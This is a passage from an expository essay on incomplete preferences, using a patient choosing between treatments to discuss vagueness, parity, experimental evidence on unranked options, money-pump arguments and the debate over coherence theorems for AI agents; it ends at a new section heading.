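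Chang answers by choosing examples in which the person seems to know everything relevant. Someone who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may like neither better, and a slightly more fragrant coffee may not change that. She has nothing more to learn about the drinks, and she is the authority on what she likes. But people can be wrong about fine differences in their own enjoyment, so the example doesn't rule out a hidden preference. The patient is also worse placed than the drinker, because she may never have lived with partial relief and may well not know how much she would value it.

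The reply depends on some fact about her that makes 0.5 her value rather than 0.48. That fact could be the choice she would reach after careful thought, or after trying both treatments. But if different ways of thinking it over would lead her to different values, it is hard to see what the fact could be.

If she does have a hidden value, a single number is an ordinary estimate of it. The doctor can average over the possible values, and asking more questions should bring the estimate closer to the hidden one.

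### Vague comparisons

The philosopher John Broome suggests that comparisons like this one are vague. A man with very little hair may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and it may likewise be indeterminate which treatment is better for the patient, or which she prefers.

On a common theory of vagueness, a statement containing a vague word is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise, false if it is false on every such way, and otherwise indeterminate. Here, each utility function compatible with her preferences is one way of making them precise.

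| Statement | Values of partial relief that make it true | Status |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers S to a 25% chance of cure | All | True |
| She prefers S to G | Above 0.4 | Indeterminate |
| She prefers neither S nor G | Exactly 0.4 | Indeterminate |
| She doesn't prefer G⁺ to S | 0.45 or more | Indeterminate |
| She prefers neither S nor G, and doesn't prefer G⁺ to S | None | False |
| She prefers S, prefers G or is indifferent between them | All | True |

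On this theory, the first and third premises of the small-improvement argument can't both be true, because no single value of partial relief makes them both true. We find them plausible because we can't truly say either that she prefers S or that she prefers G. Her preferences are complete on every way of making them precise, although no particular way is correct.

Broome also argues that vagueness rules out genuine gaps. Suppose we compare S with gambles that offer a steadily rising chance of cure, and that there is a range in which she definitely has no preference. The top of that range is presumably blurred. It might be indeterminate whether a gamble with, say, a 59% chance of cure is better than S, although S is definitely not better than the gamble. Broome's collapsing principle excludes such cases. It holds that if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better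 than y, then x is better than y. By this principle, the 59% gamble is definitely better than S, and so is every other gamble in the blurred region. A range of genuine gaps would therefore need exact edges, which are hard to believe in. Broome concludes that the whole range is vague. The principle doesn't apply inside a vague range, because there it isn't false of either option that it is better than the other.

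He supports the principle by imagining a prize that must go to the better of two candidates. If y is definitely not better and x might count as better, x should get the prize. But giving it to x could be right because x is the safe choice, even if it isn't true that x is better.

Critics also object that principles of this kind would rule out ordinary vagueness. Suppose Ann has three bald brothers, while Carl has three bald brothers and a fourth who is a borderline case. It is false that Ann has more bald brothers than Carl, and not false that Carl has more than Ann. If the principle applied to "has more bald brothers than", Carl would definitely have more, so his fourth brother would definitely be bald. Broome's defenders could limit the principle to comparisons such as "better than", but would then have to explain why those comparisons are special.

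One could also accept that gaps have exact edges that nobody can locate, but then one has less reason to deny that the patient has an unknown indifference point.

If her preference is vague, the doctor may use 0.45 only as a stipulation, much as a law might set adulthood at 18. Treating 0.45 as her true value because the decision requires a number would be what Thoma calls the precision fallacy. Asking more questions might not help, since there is no exact value for the answers to approach.

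### Parity and permissible rankings

Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that it shows that the options are incomparable. In her view, two things can be on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. If S and G are on a par, then S and G⁺ can be on a par too, even though G⁺ is better than G.

Chang argues for comparability using a chain of small changes. Mozart and Michelangelo are both great artists, but neither seems better than the other, and they don't seem exactly equal. A terrible sculptor is clearly comparable with Mozart because he is clearly worse. If his sculpture improved a little at a time, he would eventually match Michelangelo. Chang holds that a small change in one respect can't make comparable things incomparable, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart. Similarly, a 1% chance of cure is worse than S, and adding one percentage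 point at a time leads to G.

Arguments of this form can lead to false conclusions. If adding one percentage point to the chance of a cure could never turn a gamble that is worse than S into one that isn't, a certain cure would be worse than partial relief. Chang replies that a small change can affect how two things compare without affecting whether they compare at all. Someone who believes in genuine gaps will say that a small change can also affect whether they compare.

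Włodek Rabinowicz gives parity a more exact meaning by considering all the rankings that a person may reasonably have:

- x is better than y if every permissible ranking places x above y.
- x and y are equally good if every permissible ranking ties them.
- x and y are on a par if some permissible rankings place x above y and others place y above x.
- x and y are incomparable if every permissible ranking leaves them unranked.

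Each permissible ranking can place x higher, place y higher, tie them or leave them unranked. Any non-empty combination of these four can occur across the set of permissible rankings, which gives 15 possible relations between x and y. If it is reasonable to value partial relief at anything from 0.3 to 0.6, S is on a par with both G and G⁺, but G⁺ is better than G because every permissible ranking places it higher.

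The model resembles a set of compatible utility functions, but each function represents an attitude the patient is permitted to adopt, not a possible description of the attitude she has. She could have a definite value of 0.45 even though the treatments are on a par, and another patient could reasonably have a value of 0.35. She can therefore use one number without claiming that everyone should use it. However, the model provides no way to find out which values are permissible, and the boundary between 0.30 and 0.29 may be as vague as the one Broome worried about.

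No single utility function can represent parity, since one number can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another. If S and G are on a par, assigning S a utility 0.05 higher than G's describes an attitude the patient has adopted but doesn't show that S is the better treatment.

### Stated ranges and paid delays

Experimenters can't observe a missing preference directly. They can offer people an alternative to choosing, but people may take it because they have a preference but don't know what it is, because they are indifferent, or because they like leaving the outcome to chance.

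The simplest method is to ask people for a range. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) defines what such a question should measure. A person prefers a lottery to small sure amounts and prefers large sure amounts to the lottery. Between these is a range of amounts where she has no strict preference, and its width measures how imprecise her attitude to risk is. For small gambles, this width is proportional to the difference between the highest and lowest risk aversion among her utility functions. For example, a coin toss to win or lose £10 has a variance of 100. If her risk aversion (the r of the first section) lies between 0.01 and 0.03, the toss is worth between about −£1.50 and −£0.50 to her, so the width is about £1.

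As Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) report in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) used price lists, in which one of the two options changes in value from row to row. People marked the row at which they would switch from one option to the other, and could also mark any rows where they weren't sure of their preference. Across all the questions, 87% of people marked rows as unsure at least once. Butler and Loomes (2007) asked people for a range of sure amounts and a range of probabilities for each of two lotteries, and compared these ranges with repeated choices between the lotteries. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, point out that neither study gave people a financial incentive to report their ranges accurately.

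A wide range of sure amounts can't reflect indifference, because anyone who likes money prefers the larger amounts in the range to the smaller ones. Nor does it reflect a taste for randomising if nobody is offered a coin toss. But a person who has a definite value and can't locate it would also say she was unsure, so we can't tell from a stated range whether she lacks a preference or doesn't know what it is.

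Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) asked subjects to choose between risky prospects and sure amounts, and allowed them to postpone a choice to a later session. Some postponed even at a small cost, which Danan and Ziegelmeyer took to reveal true indecisiveness. An indifferent person has no reason to pay for a delay, so the cost helps to exclude indifference. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that this reading must assume a link between missing preferences and a desire for flexibility. The experiment also cannot easily show that a preference is missing rather than unknown. Paying for a delay makes sense for someone who expects to work out what she prefers before the next session, but not for someone who has no preference to discover, since she would face the same difficulty later.

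In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes and colleagues report a similar experiment with headsets instead of gambles. One group had to choose, and the other could pay a small fee to defer until the end of the experiment. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, 35% of subjects deferred at least once, and choices were more coherent when people could defer. For most of those who deferred, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than ordinary utility maximisation did. Because the goods were riskless, attitudes to risk can't explain the hesitation, but the subjects may still have deferred to get more time to think.

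### Choosing to leave it to chance

Agranov and Ortoleva let people randomise in each row of a price list. Nielsen and Rigotti report that between 50% and 75% of subjects did so in a way that fits imprecise preferences, typically over several consecutive rows. Indifference doesn't explain this, because someone who prefers more money to less can't be exactly indifferent in all those rows. But some people with complete preferences may also randomise because they like a mixture of the two options better than either one.

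People might choose at random to hedge. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet on either colour could have any chance of winning. Tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. A cautious person may prefer that to choosing a colour outright.

Cettolin and Riedl's experiment used two urns of 100 balls. Subjects picked a winning colour and won €15 if a ball of that colour was drawn from the urn they had chosen. They knew the contents of Urn A, whose share of red balls fell from 100% to zero in steps of five percentage points over 21 decisions. A colleague had filled Urn B with red and black balls in proportions that nobody else knew. In each decision, subjects could choose an urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device chose for them. Someone who assigns Urn B a single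 chance of winning should be indifferent at most once, but about half the subjects said they were indifferent repeatedly.

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, ran a second experiment on the people who had shown this pattern, to separate incomplete preferences from a taste for randomising. As Halevy and colleagues explain, the experiment measured how much these people would pay to randomise. Someone who strictly prefers the mixture should pay something for it, while someone who uses it only because she can't choose may pay nothing. About half of the group behaved as though they had incomplete preferences, about a third as though they liked randomising, and the rest in a way that fitted both. So roughly a quarter of all subjects showed gaps in their preferences that a taste for randomising can't explain.

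These gaps came from unknown odds, whereas the patient knows the odds and is unsure how to value partial relief. In another of Cettolin and Riedl's experiments, which is closer to her situation, subjects chose between a sure payment and gambles with known odds. Hardly anyone used the indifference option more than once, so few subjects can have had a wide gap in their attitude to risk, at least for small sums of money.

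Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill found a way to test for incomplete preferences without measuring willingness to pay. They showed 218 University of Toronto students pairs of shapes and let them bet on which was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. For each shape, a student stated the known chance of winning the prize that she valued as much as a bet on that shape, as either a single figure or an interval. The computer drew a chance at random. If it was above her interval, she received a lottery with that chance of winning, and if it was below, she received the bet. If it fell inside, a coin toss decided which she received. She could also choose directly between the bets on the two shapes, or mix them.

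Suppose she gives an interval of 45% to 55% for both shapes. If her preferences are complete and she treats each question separately, we can reason as follows:

1. When the lottery offers a 55% chance, she accepts a coin toss between the lottery and a bet on the left shape. The toss must be at least as good for her as the lottery.
2. The same is true of a toss between the lottery and a bet on the right shape.
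3. If she likes hedging, or at least doesn't mind it, an even mixture of the two tosses is also at least as good as the lottery.
4. In this mixture, she gets the 55% lottery half the time. Otherwise she bets on left or right with equal probability, which wins 50% of the time whichever shape is larger. Her overall chance is 52.5%.

So a 52.5% chance of the prize would have to be at least as good as a 55% chance of it, which is absurd. If her preferences are incomplete, the first step fails, because accepting the toss shows only that she didn't prefer the lottery, not that the toss was at least as good.

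Students gave at least one interval in 41% of rounds, and in 43% of those rounds complete preferences could not explain their answers, even allowing for a taste for hedging. Of the cases where students mixed the two bets, indifference explained 32% and a taste for hedging could explain another 38%. The remaining 30% are evidence of incomplete preferences. The true share may be higher, because incomplete preferences can also produce answers that look like hedging.

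One comparison used two squares and two rectangles with almost the same areas. Students could judge the squares by the length of one side, but had to combine two lengths for the rectangles.

| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Correct bets | 58.1% | 55.3% |
| Gave exactly 50% for both shapes | 50% | 18% |
| Gave at least one interval | 32% | 54% |
| No complete preferences with a taste for hedging fit | 19% | 28% |
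| Median response time | 38.7 seconds | 48.4 seconds |

Students were about equally good at finding the larger shape in both pairs, but they treated the squares more like a tie and the rectangles more like things they couldn't compare. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this difference. The experiment separates incomplete preferences from indifference and from hedging better than the earlier ones did. But everyone wanted to win, and one shape was larger, so a student with a ruler would have known which bet she preferred. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether some choices would remain unranked even after all the facts were known.

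### Saying "I don't know"

Nielsen and Rigotti let people report directly that they couldn't rank two gambles. Their main sample was 639 Americans recruited online, who received $5 and had a 10% chance of a bonus averaging $12.10. The gambles depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $14 if the word wasn't a verb and $2 if it was. In each of 50 comparisons, people could rank one gamble above the other, rank them exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

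Paying people for a choice would have forced them to choose, so Nielsen and Rigotti told them that an algorithm would use their answers to infer which of two other gambles they preferred, and pay them accordingly. The algorithm ignored any comparison marked "don't know". This gave people a reason to state any preference they had and to choose "don't know" otherwise. Halevy and colleagues object that the method doesn't guarantee that answering honestly is in people's interest, and that people who strictly prefer a mixture can't convey this to the algorithm. But choosing "don't know" didn't produce a coin toss, so liking coin tosses wasn't an obvious reason to choose it.

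In Nielsen and Rigotti's study, 39% of people answered "don't know" at least once. These people gave that answer in only about 7% of their comparisons, or about 3% of all comparisons in the study. When people were asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know, so most people could tell the two answers apart. They also answered "don't know" for gambles whose payoffs were further apart than those they ranked the same, which supports the idea that large trade-offs are harder to judge than small ones.

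The gaps didn't come mainly from unclear odds. Of the people who were certain how likely a verb was, 36% reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who were uncertain. In a version with known odds, the figure was 37%. This seems to conflict with Cettolin and Riedl's finding for gambles with known odds, but both results can hold if gaps in people's attitude to risk are common and narrow. A person who is unsure about two or three comparisons in 50 may never choose an indifference option twice on a list of sure payments.

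An additional experiment with 200 people shows how hard it is to interpret "don't know". Nielsen and Rigotti replaced some payoffs with symbols that stood for unknown amounts of money. When two gambles were identical except that one contained x and the other y, 36% of people said they didn't know how they ranked them. But x was $2 and y was $5, so anyone who likes money would have had a clear preference after learning the amounts. People can therefore answer "don't know" because they lack a fact as well as because they have no preference. The reasons people gave in the main experiment don't separate these two cases either. Of those who had answered "don't know", 75% said they didn't know which gamble they preferred, and 17% said they didn't know how to compare them.

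Nielsen and Rigotti also made the same people choose in every comparison, without the option of saying they didn't know. When people had stated a strict preference with that option available, they picked the other gamble 14% of the time once they had to choose. If we count such reversals as signs of incomplete preferences, 98% of people have incomplete preferences. But random mistakes could also produce a figure that high. Someone with complete preferences who made a mistake 14% of the time would have only about one chance in a thousand of making 45 comparisons without a reversal. Reversals were most common in the comparisons where other people most often said they didn't know, which may mean that those comparisons are hard to make. But people with precise preferences and unsteady judgement would also reverse most often where the gambles were close in value.

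*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment that avoided risk and let people select several options from a menu, which makes it easier to distinguish indifference from a missing preference. Models of stable preferences that allowed for both explained the choices of nearly 60% of subjects well. These subjects' preferences typically included some genuine indifference, so an experiment that treats every failure to choose as a missing preference will find too many missing preferences.

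### The gap between gaining and losing

People also commonly say they would demand much more to give up a little of something than they would pay for a little more of it. In *Introduction*, Mandler gives the example of pollution, where people consistently rate the harm of a slight increase far above the benefit of a slight clean-up. If their indifference curves were smooth, the two values would be almost equal for small changes.

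Mandler explains the difference with a range of marginal valuations. Suppose a resident thinks a small improvement in the air could reasonably be worth anything from £20 to £80. If she accepts a change from the status quo only when every valuation in the range supports it, she will pay at most £20 for cleaner air and demand at least £80 to accept an equal loss. She judges each change by the valuation least favourable to it, so the difference can arise even if she feels losses no more intensely than gains.

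Someone with complete preferences could also have a band if her indifference curves are kinked. But Mandler shows that if the band is wider than some minimum at every combination of goods, her preferences must be incomplete under mild conditions. Roughly, an ordinary indifference curve can bend sharply in a few places, but not everywhere without turning back on itself. So finding a band at one combination doesn't distinguish the two explanations, while finding such a band at every combination would favour incompleteness.

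Even then, other explanations are possible. Some people may dislike losses more than they like gains, so that their preferences depend on what they already have. Others may have a definite value but not know it, and may bid low and ask high to avoid a bad deal. Indifference is a poor explanation, because someone who was indifferent to a small trade would accept it once the terms improved slightly.

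Which explanation is right matters for public decisions. If cleaning the air costs £50 per resident, a band of valuations from £20 to £80 supports neither the clean-up nor rejecting it. Mandler says economists have often avoided this result by using the smallest valuation people report, which biases their advice against public goods. Rejecting the clean-up would be correct if £20 were everyone's true value, but if people have no value more precise than the band, the rejection reflects the economist's choice of number.

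### Finding a preference or forming one

Asking people in different ways and comparing their answers should show whether they have a hidden value. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment by Tversky and colleagues about a polluted beach. One programme would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean it partly for $250,000. When asked to choose, 48% of 104 people picked the complete clean-up. Another 170 people saw one programme's cost and named the cost at which the other would be equally attractive. Only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up.

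If both groups had the same mix of definite preferences, at least one method measured many of them wrongly. Someone who believes in hidden preferences can say that choosing makes people focus too much on the pollution, or that naming a cost makes them focus too much on money, but then has to explain which method reveals their true preferences. Cailloux and Destercke count something as a preference only if it stays the same for a reasonable time and under irrelevant changes in how the options are presented. By that standard, many people had no preference about the beach, although they all gave an answer.

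Practice can make people more consistent. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* reports some evidence that people who had to choose learned their preferences during the experiment, without any new information. They may have been discovering what they wanted, or they may have settled on a rule early on and then followed it. Nielsen and Rigotti also raise the possibility that many of their own subjects ranked every pair only because they had adopted a rule for doing so.

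To tell the two apart, an experimenter could start people at different points and check whether they reach the same value. The patient's doctor can do this on a small scale. On one visit, he could offer a 30% chance of cure and raise it until she stops preferring partial relief. On another, he could start at 60% and lower it until she stops preferring the gamble. If she stops at about 0.45 both times, and gives the same answer a week later, he has some reason to treat 0.45 as her value and recommend S. If she stops at 0.35 on the way up and 0.55 on the way down, he would reach a definite recommendation from either number, but it would be G if he started low and S if he started high.

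## Do incomplete preferences lead to sure losses?

A patient who has no indifference point to discover might still have a reason to adopt one. If the gaps in her preferences let other people take her money and give her nothing in return, she would do better to close those gaps. Philosophers call a series of offers that has this effect a money pump.

### Two swaps and a fee

The patient has a prescription for S. The clinic offers to swap it for G, and she may accept, since she has no preference between them. The clinic then offers to swap G for S⁻, which is S with a £10 fee. Suppose the fee is as bad for her as losing one percentage point of her chance of cure, so S⁻ is worth u − 0.01, where u is the utility of partial relief. G is better than S⁻ if u is below 0.41 and worse if u is above it, so G and S⁻ are also unranked, and she may accept again. She has then paid £10 for a treatment she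 already had, and S⁻ is worse than S on every compatible utility function.

The clinic can then offer her G with a £10 fee, then S with a £20 fee, and so on, with each new offer unranked against what she holds. Ten rounds would leave her as much worse off as losing ten percentage points of her chance of cure.

But given her preferences, maximality permits both of the original swaps without requiring either. If she decides each one by tossing a coin, she has a 1/2 chance of keeping S, a 1/4 chance of ending up with G and a 1/4 chance of ending up with S⁻.

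Preferences that run in a circle are more dangerous. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. He holds A, and a dean offers him C for a $20 bribe, then B for another $20, then A again for a third. He prefers each offer to what he has, so he accepts all three and ends up with his original contract and $60 less. He could avoid this by looking ahead, but Gustafsson constructs another series of offers in which he loses money even if he does. Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. The patient's two swaps are non-forcing, because she could rationally refuse either.

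### Paying to avoid a worse choice

Gustafsson nevertheless thinks that the patient's first swap is irrational if she knows what the clinic will offer next. His argument has four steps:

1. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something she could have kept for free, so accepting both swaps is irrational.
2. If her beliefs and preferences are rational but a series of her choices is not, at least one choice in the series must be irrational.
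3. The second swap is not irrational, because S is no longer available and she doesn't prefer G to S⁻. So the first swap must be.
4. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she actually does afterwards. So the first swap is irrational even if she then keeps G.

A patient who accepts this argument will refuse the first swap, and the clinic will gain nothing. But Gustafsson shows that the same caution leaves her vulnerable to a longer series of offers. Suppose the clinic announces the following plan, in which the series ends as soon as she accepts an offer.

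| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S with a £10 fee | Offer 2 |
| 2 | S with a £20 fee | Offer 3 |
| 3 | G | Offer 4 |
| 4 | G with a £10 fee | S for free |

She works backwards from the end:

- At offer 4, S and G with a fee are unranked, so she might choose either.
- At offer 3, refusing could therefore leave her with G and a fee, which is worse than G. It couldn't get her anything she prefers to G, so she would accept G.
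- At offer 2, she is really choosing between S with a £20 fee and G. These are unranked, so she might choose either.
- At offer 1, refusing could leave her paying £20 for S, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to S with a £10 fee. So she accepts and pays £10.

She could have kept S for free by refusing all four offers. If small changes in price would not alter her preferences, the clinic could keep adding earlier offers until she paid a large sum at the start.

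Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires complete preferences. He doesn't think it matters that no real clinic behaves like this, because he assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force an irrational choice in any possible situation. He requires only that the patient can reach an opinion about any two options when she compares them, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums.

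The argument applies only to gaps that remain whichever of the two options gets slightly worse, and the patient's gap between S and G easily meets this condition. A more controversial assumption is decision-tree separability, which holds that whether an option is rational at a given point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Without it, the patient could reject S⁻ because she has just given up S, and step 3 of Gustafsson's argument would fail.

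### Keeping what she has

In *Introduction*, Mandler agrees that agents who choose arbitrarily when they lack a preference endanger goals such as having more money. He thinks the most obvious protection is to leave the status quo only for something better, so the patient should refuse to swap S for G. Every swap she accepts is then an improvement, so no series of swaps can leave her worse off than she began, even if she doesn't know which offers are coming.

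No complete ranking explains her choices either. She keeps S when the clinic offers G⁺ (the version of G with a 45% chance of cure), and keeps G when it offers S. If a complete ranking explained both choices, S would be at least as good as G⁺, and G at least as good as S. G would then be at least as good as G⁺, but she prefers G⁺ to G. Mandler concludes that people can break the classical axioms while following rules that never lead to a dominated outcome. He suggests that the "status quo bias" documented by behavioural economists may be a sensible way for people without settled preferences to avoid such outcomes.

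The status quo rule prevents sure losses, but it can make her miss sure gains. Suppose she has G, and the clinic offers to swap it for S and then to swap S for G⁺. Accepting both swaps would leave her with G⁺, which is better than G on every compatible function. But she refuses the first swap because she doesn't prefer S to G, so she keeps G.

### Remembering what she turned down

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) proposes a different policy, which is never to choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. The patient may swap S for G, but she then refuses S⁻ because it is worse than S, which she gave up. The policy also protects her against the clinic's four offers. She knows that if she turned down G at offer 3, she wouldn't accept G with a fee at offer 4, so she can safely refuse offer 3 and go on refusing until she gets S for free.

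Thornley shows that this policy will never make her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she can predict her own choices. Suppose she turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. She prefers Y to Z, but the policy excludes Y because Y is worse than X, so she has to take Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Turning down X could therefore lead only to something worse, and she would have foreseen this and taken X.

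Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves a more general result about a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. An agent who follows it considers the plans she can still carry out and sets aside those her preferences rule out. She may then pick any remaining plan that wasn't worse than another remaining plan at an earlier point. Petersen shows that this agent never accepts a sure loss, misses a sure gain, or has to choose against her preferences. The result also covers decisions that involve chance, provided the agent has precise probabilities.

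An agent who looks ahead still needs the clause about earlier points. Petersen proves that if she works backwards from the end but compares only the options she still has, she can end up with an option worse than another she could have had.

Petersen doesn't require transitivity, but does exclude circular preferences like the professor's. If each option in a chain is at least as good as the next, and at least one is strictly preferred to the next, the chain may not lead back to its starting point. With circular preferences, the protective policy would conflict with what the agent wants. After swapping A for C, the professor would have to refuse B because it is worse than A, even though he prefers B to C.

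Real people may not meet this condition. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that incompleteness and intransitivity appear together in its data on choice under uncertainty. It notes that preferences can be both incomplete and cyclic and still be coherent in principle, but that nobody has yet developed and tested a model of such preferences in the standard framework for risk. Petersen's guarantee covers people who are merely undecided, but it may not cover everyone with incomplete preferences.

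### Whether the past should count

Gustafsson replied to Thornley in an online discussion that when the patient has G and the clinic offers S⁻, she has no reason to rule out S⁻, even if she has forgotten nothing. S is gone, and S⁻ isn't worse than anything she can still get. A second patient who arrives with G and was never offered S may accept S⁻. Both patients have the same options, so it is hard to see why the first should refuse.

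Critics reject separability, the assumption behind this reply. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that separability in effect treats agents as if they had no memory. *On Money-Pump Arguments* points out that separability excludes agents who decide on a plan in advance and keep to it.

The patient can avoid the loss by refusing S⁻ and keeping G. Gustafsson agrees that this is permissible, though he may be right that rationality doesn't require it. Because G and S⁻ are unranked, she gives up nothing she prefers by using her earlier choice to decide between them.

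This also weakens the argument from the four offers. The patient pays £10 at the start because she might otherwise make a bad choice later. If she has always followed Thornley's policy, she has good evidence that she won't make that choice. Gustafsson still requires her to guard against it, because he counts every choice she could rationally make as a possible outcome, even one she is certain not to make. Someone who accepts separability may conclude that her preferences are irrational, but their being irrational doesn't mean she will lose money.

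A patient who knows that she tends to accept whatever the clinic suggests, however, can't rely on her own resolve. For her, refusing the first swap is a sensible precaution, and settling on a number might be another.

### Filling the gaps in advance

Thornley was responding to a debate about whether advanced AI systems must end up maximising expected utility. Many people had cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one worse than another it could have followed. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. Losses don't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete preferences. Gustafsson's arguments are not theorems either, because they rest on assumptions that one can reject. His arguments for the other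 axioms also assume completeness, so they cannot establish expected utility maximisation without it.

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them even if nobody is trying to exploit it. In their example, John and David share a pizza and change the topping only if both prefer the new one. Both like sausage best and cheese least, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni, so their preferences as a pair are incomplete.

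Suppose they start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. The last two columns of the table show how often, out of 64, they end up with each topping.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility | With vetoes | With a contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 14 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
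| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37 | 37 |

Before the offers begin, they sign a contract. John gives up his veto on changing from mushroom to anchovy. A random draw then gives David a 2/3 chance of losing his veto on changing from anchovy to pepperoni. John's concession makes anchovy more common and David's makes it rarer, and with a 2/3 chance these effects cancel out. Overall, they get pepperoni instead of mushroom 3 times in 64. Each man's expected utility rises from 3.23 to 3.28.

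The random draw ensures that both men gain under any utilities that preserve their rankings. If both gave up their vetoes for certain, they would get anchovy only 7 times in 64. David would still gain slightly with the utilities in the table, but he would lose if anchovy were worth 3.9 to him. With the random draw, he would gain in both cases.

The patient resembles John and David if we imagine her as two parts, one that values partial relief at 0.3 and one that values it at 0.6. Mushroom corresponds to G, pepperoni to G⁺ and anchovy to S. If she swaps only when both parts agree, she could gain by committing in advance to accept some swaps that one part dislikes.

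Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and discuss several conditions it needs:

- The agent makes a swap only if all its utility functions favour it.
- It ignores later offers when it decides on a swap, but takes them into account when it signs the contract. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is odd, but suggest that it could fit an agent whose preferences were shaped beforehand by a designer or by evolution.
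- All parts of the agent have the same beliefs about which offers are coming.
- The relevant offers all have some chance of arising.

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that the argument depends mainly on the first condition. He suggests another rule, Caprice, which excludes a series of swaps if another available series leads to something at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one. Under Caprice, a patient who has G and knows that she can swap it for S and then swap S for G⁺ won't keep G, because G⁺ is better, so she makes the gain without first completing her preferences.

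Wentworth answers that agents rarely know which swaps they will be offered. Thornley extends the rule to cover this. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the clinic will offer G⁺ after the patient takes S, and she would accept it with probability p. Taking S is then a lottery that gives her G⁺ with probability 0.5p and S otherwise. She can compare this lottery with G and avoid any plan that is worse than another. If she doesn't know that G⁺ might be available, she may miss it, but then she won't notice the loss and has no reason to change her preferences.

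That leaves the case in which a designer who looks ahead chooses the preferences of an agent who doesn't. Thornley argues that committing the agent to one option over another helps only if the designer also expects some opportunities more often than others. Suppose the agent has no preference between A and B. Half the time, choosing A makes it miss an improved version of A, and half the time, choosing B makes it miss an improved version of B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so committing it to A or to B wouldn't help.

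Wentworth and Lorell are right that vetoing every unranked swap can leave both people worse off, but John and David gain because they plan ahead. A pair who followed Caprice from the start would reject the plan to veto every such swap, because the contract is better for both of them.

### Does planning ahead complete her preferences?

Wentworth raises another objection in a comment on Petersen's proof. An agent who follows Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. On this view, the rule merely fills all the gaps in the agent's preferences at once.

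Petersen replies that an agent can choose a plan without preferring it. Petersen's example is a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the water, we can predict where it will go, but it might walk to the hay if it faced the same choice again. Petersen also proves that if no new options appear, the agent can still choose arbitrarily among the best ones.

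Unforeseen options can remove some of this freedom. If the patient swaps S for G and the clinic then unexpectedly offers S⁻, she must keep G, although she has no preference between G and S⁻. Petersen shows that an agent always has at least as many options open as there are groups of mutually comparable options. But this bound assumes that comparability is transitive, and the patient's isn't, because she can compare a 25% chance of cure with both S and G but can't compare S with G. Petersen also shows that the patient can still choose any of several mutually incomparable options if none is worse than anything she has encountered.

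Repeated choices can narrow her range even without swaps or fees. Suppose she needs treatment for a knee and a shoulder, values partial relief equally for both, and adds the two utilities. On Tuesday she chooses between S and G⁺ for her knee, and on Thursday between S and G for her shoulder.

| Knee | Shoulder | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| S | S | 2u |
| S | G | u + 0.40 |
| G⁺ | S | u + 0.45 |
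| G⁺ | G | 0.85 |

Choosing S for the knee and G for the shoulder is always 0.05 worse than choosing G⁺ for the knee and S for the shoulder. So if she takes S on Tuesday, a planner's rule like Caprice requires her to take S again on Thursday. She must then act as though partial relief were worth at least 0.40, which she had not decided before. If she takes G⁺ on Tuesday, she can still choose either treatment on Thursday.

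Wentworth's objection has some force here. If the patient remembers her choices and keeps avoiding combinations that are worse on every function, she will trade partial relief against chances of cure at an increasingly consistent rate. Each choice of S over a gamble sets a lower limit on that rate, and each choice of a gamble over S sets an upper limit. But she can begin with S or G⁺ without making a mistake. Another patient with the same preferences could begin differently and end up with a different rate, and neither rate would have been part of their preferences at the start.

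## Gambles over options that cannot be ranked

Most of the rules so far assume that an agent should prefer one option to another if it has a higher expected utility on every compatible utility function. This assumption is open to doubt when chance decides which of several unranked prizes she gets. An option can then have a higher expected utility on every such function even though, whatever the outcome, she wouldn't prefer its prize to the one the other option would have given her.

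### A dollar in one of two boxes

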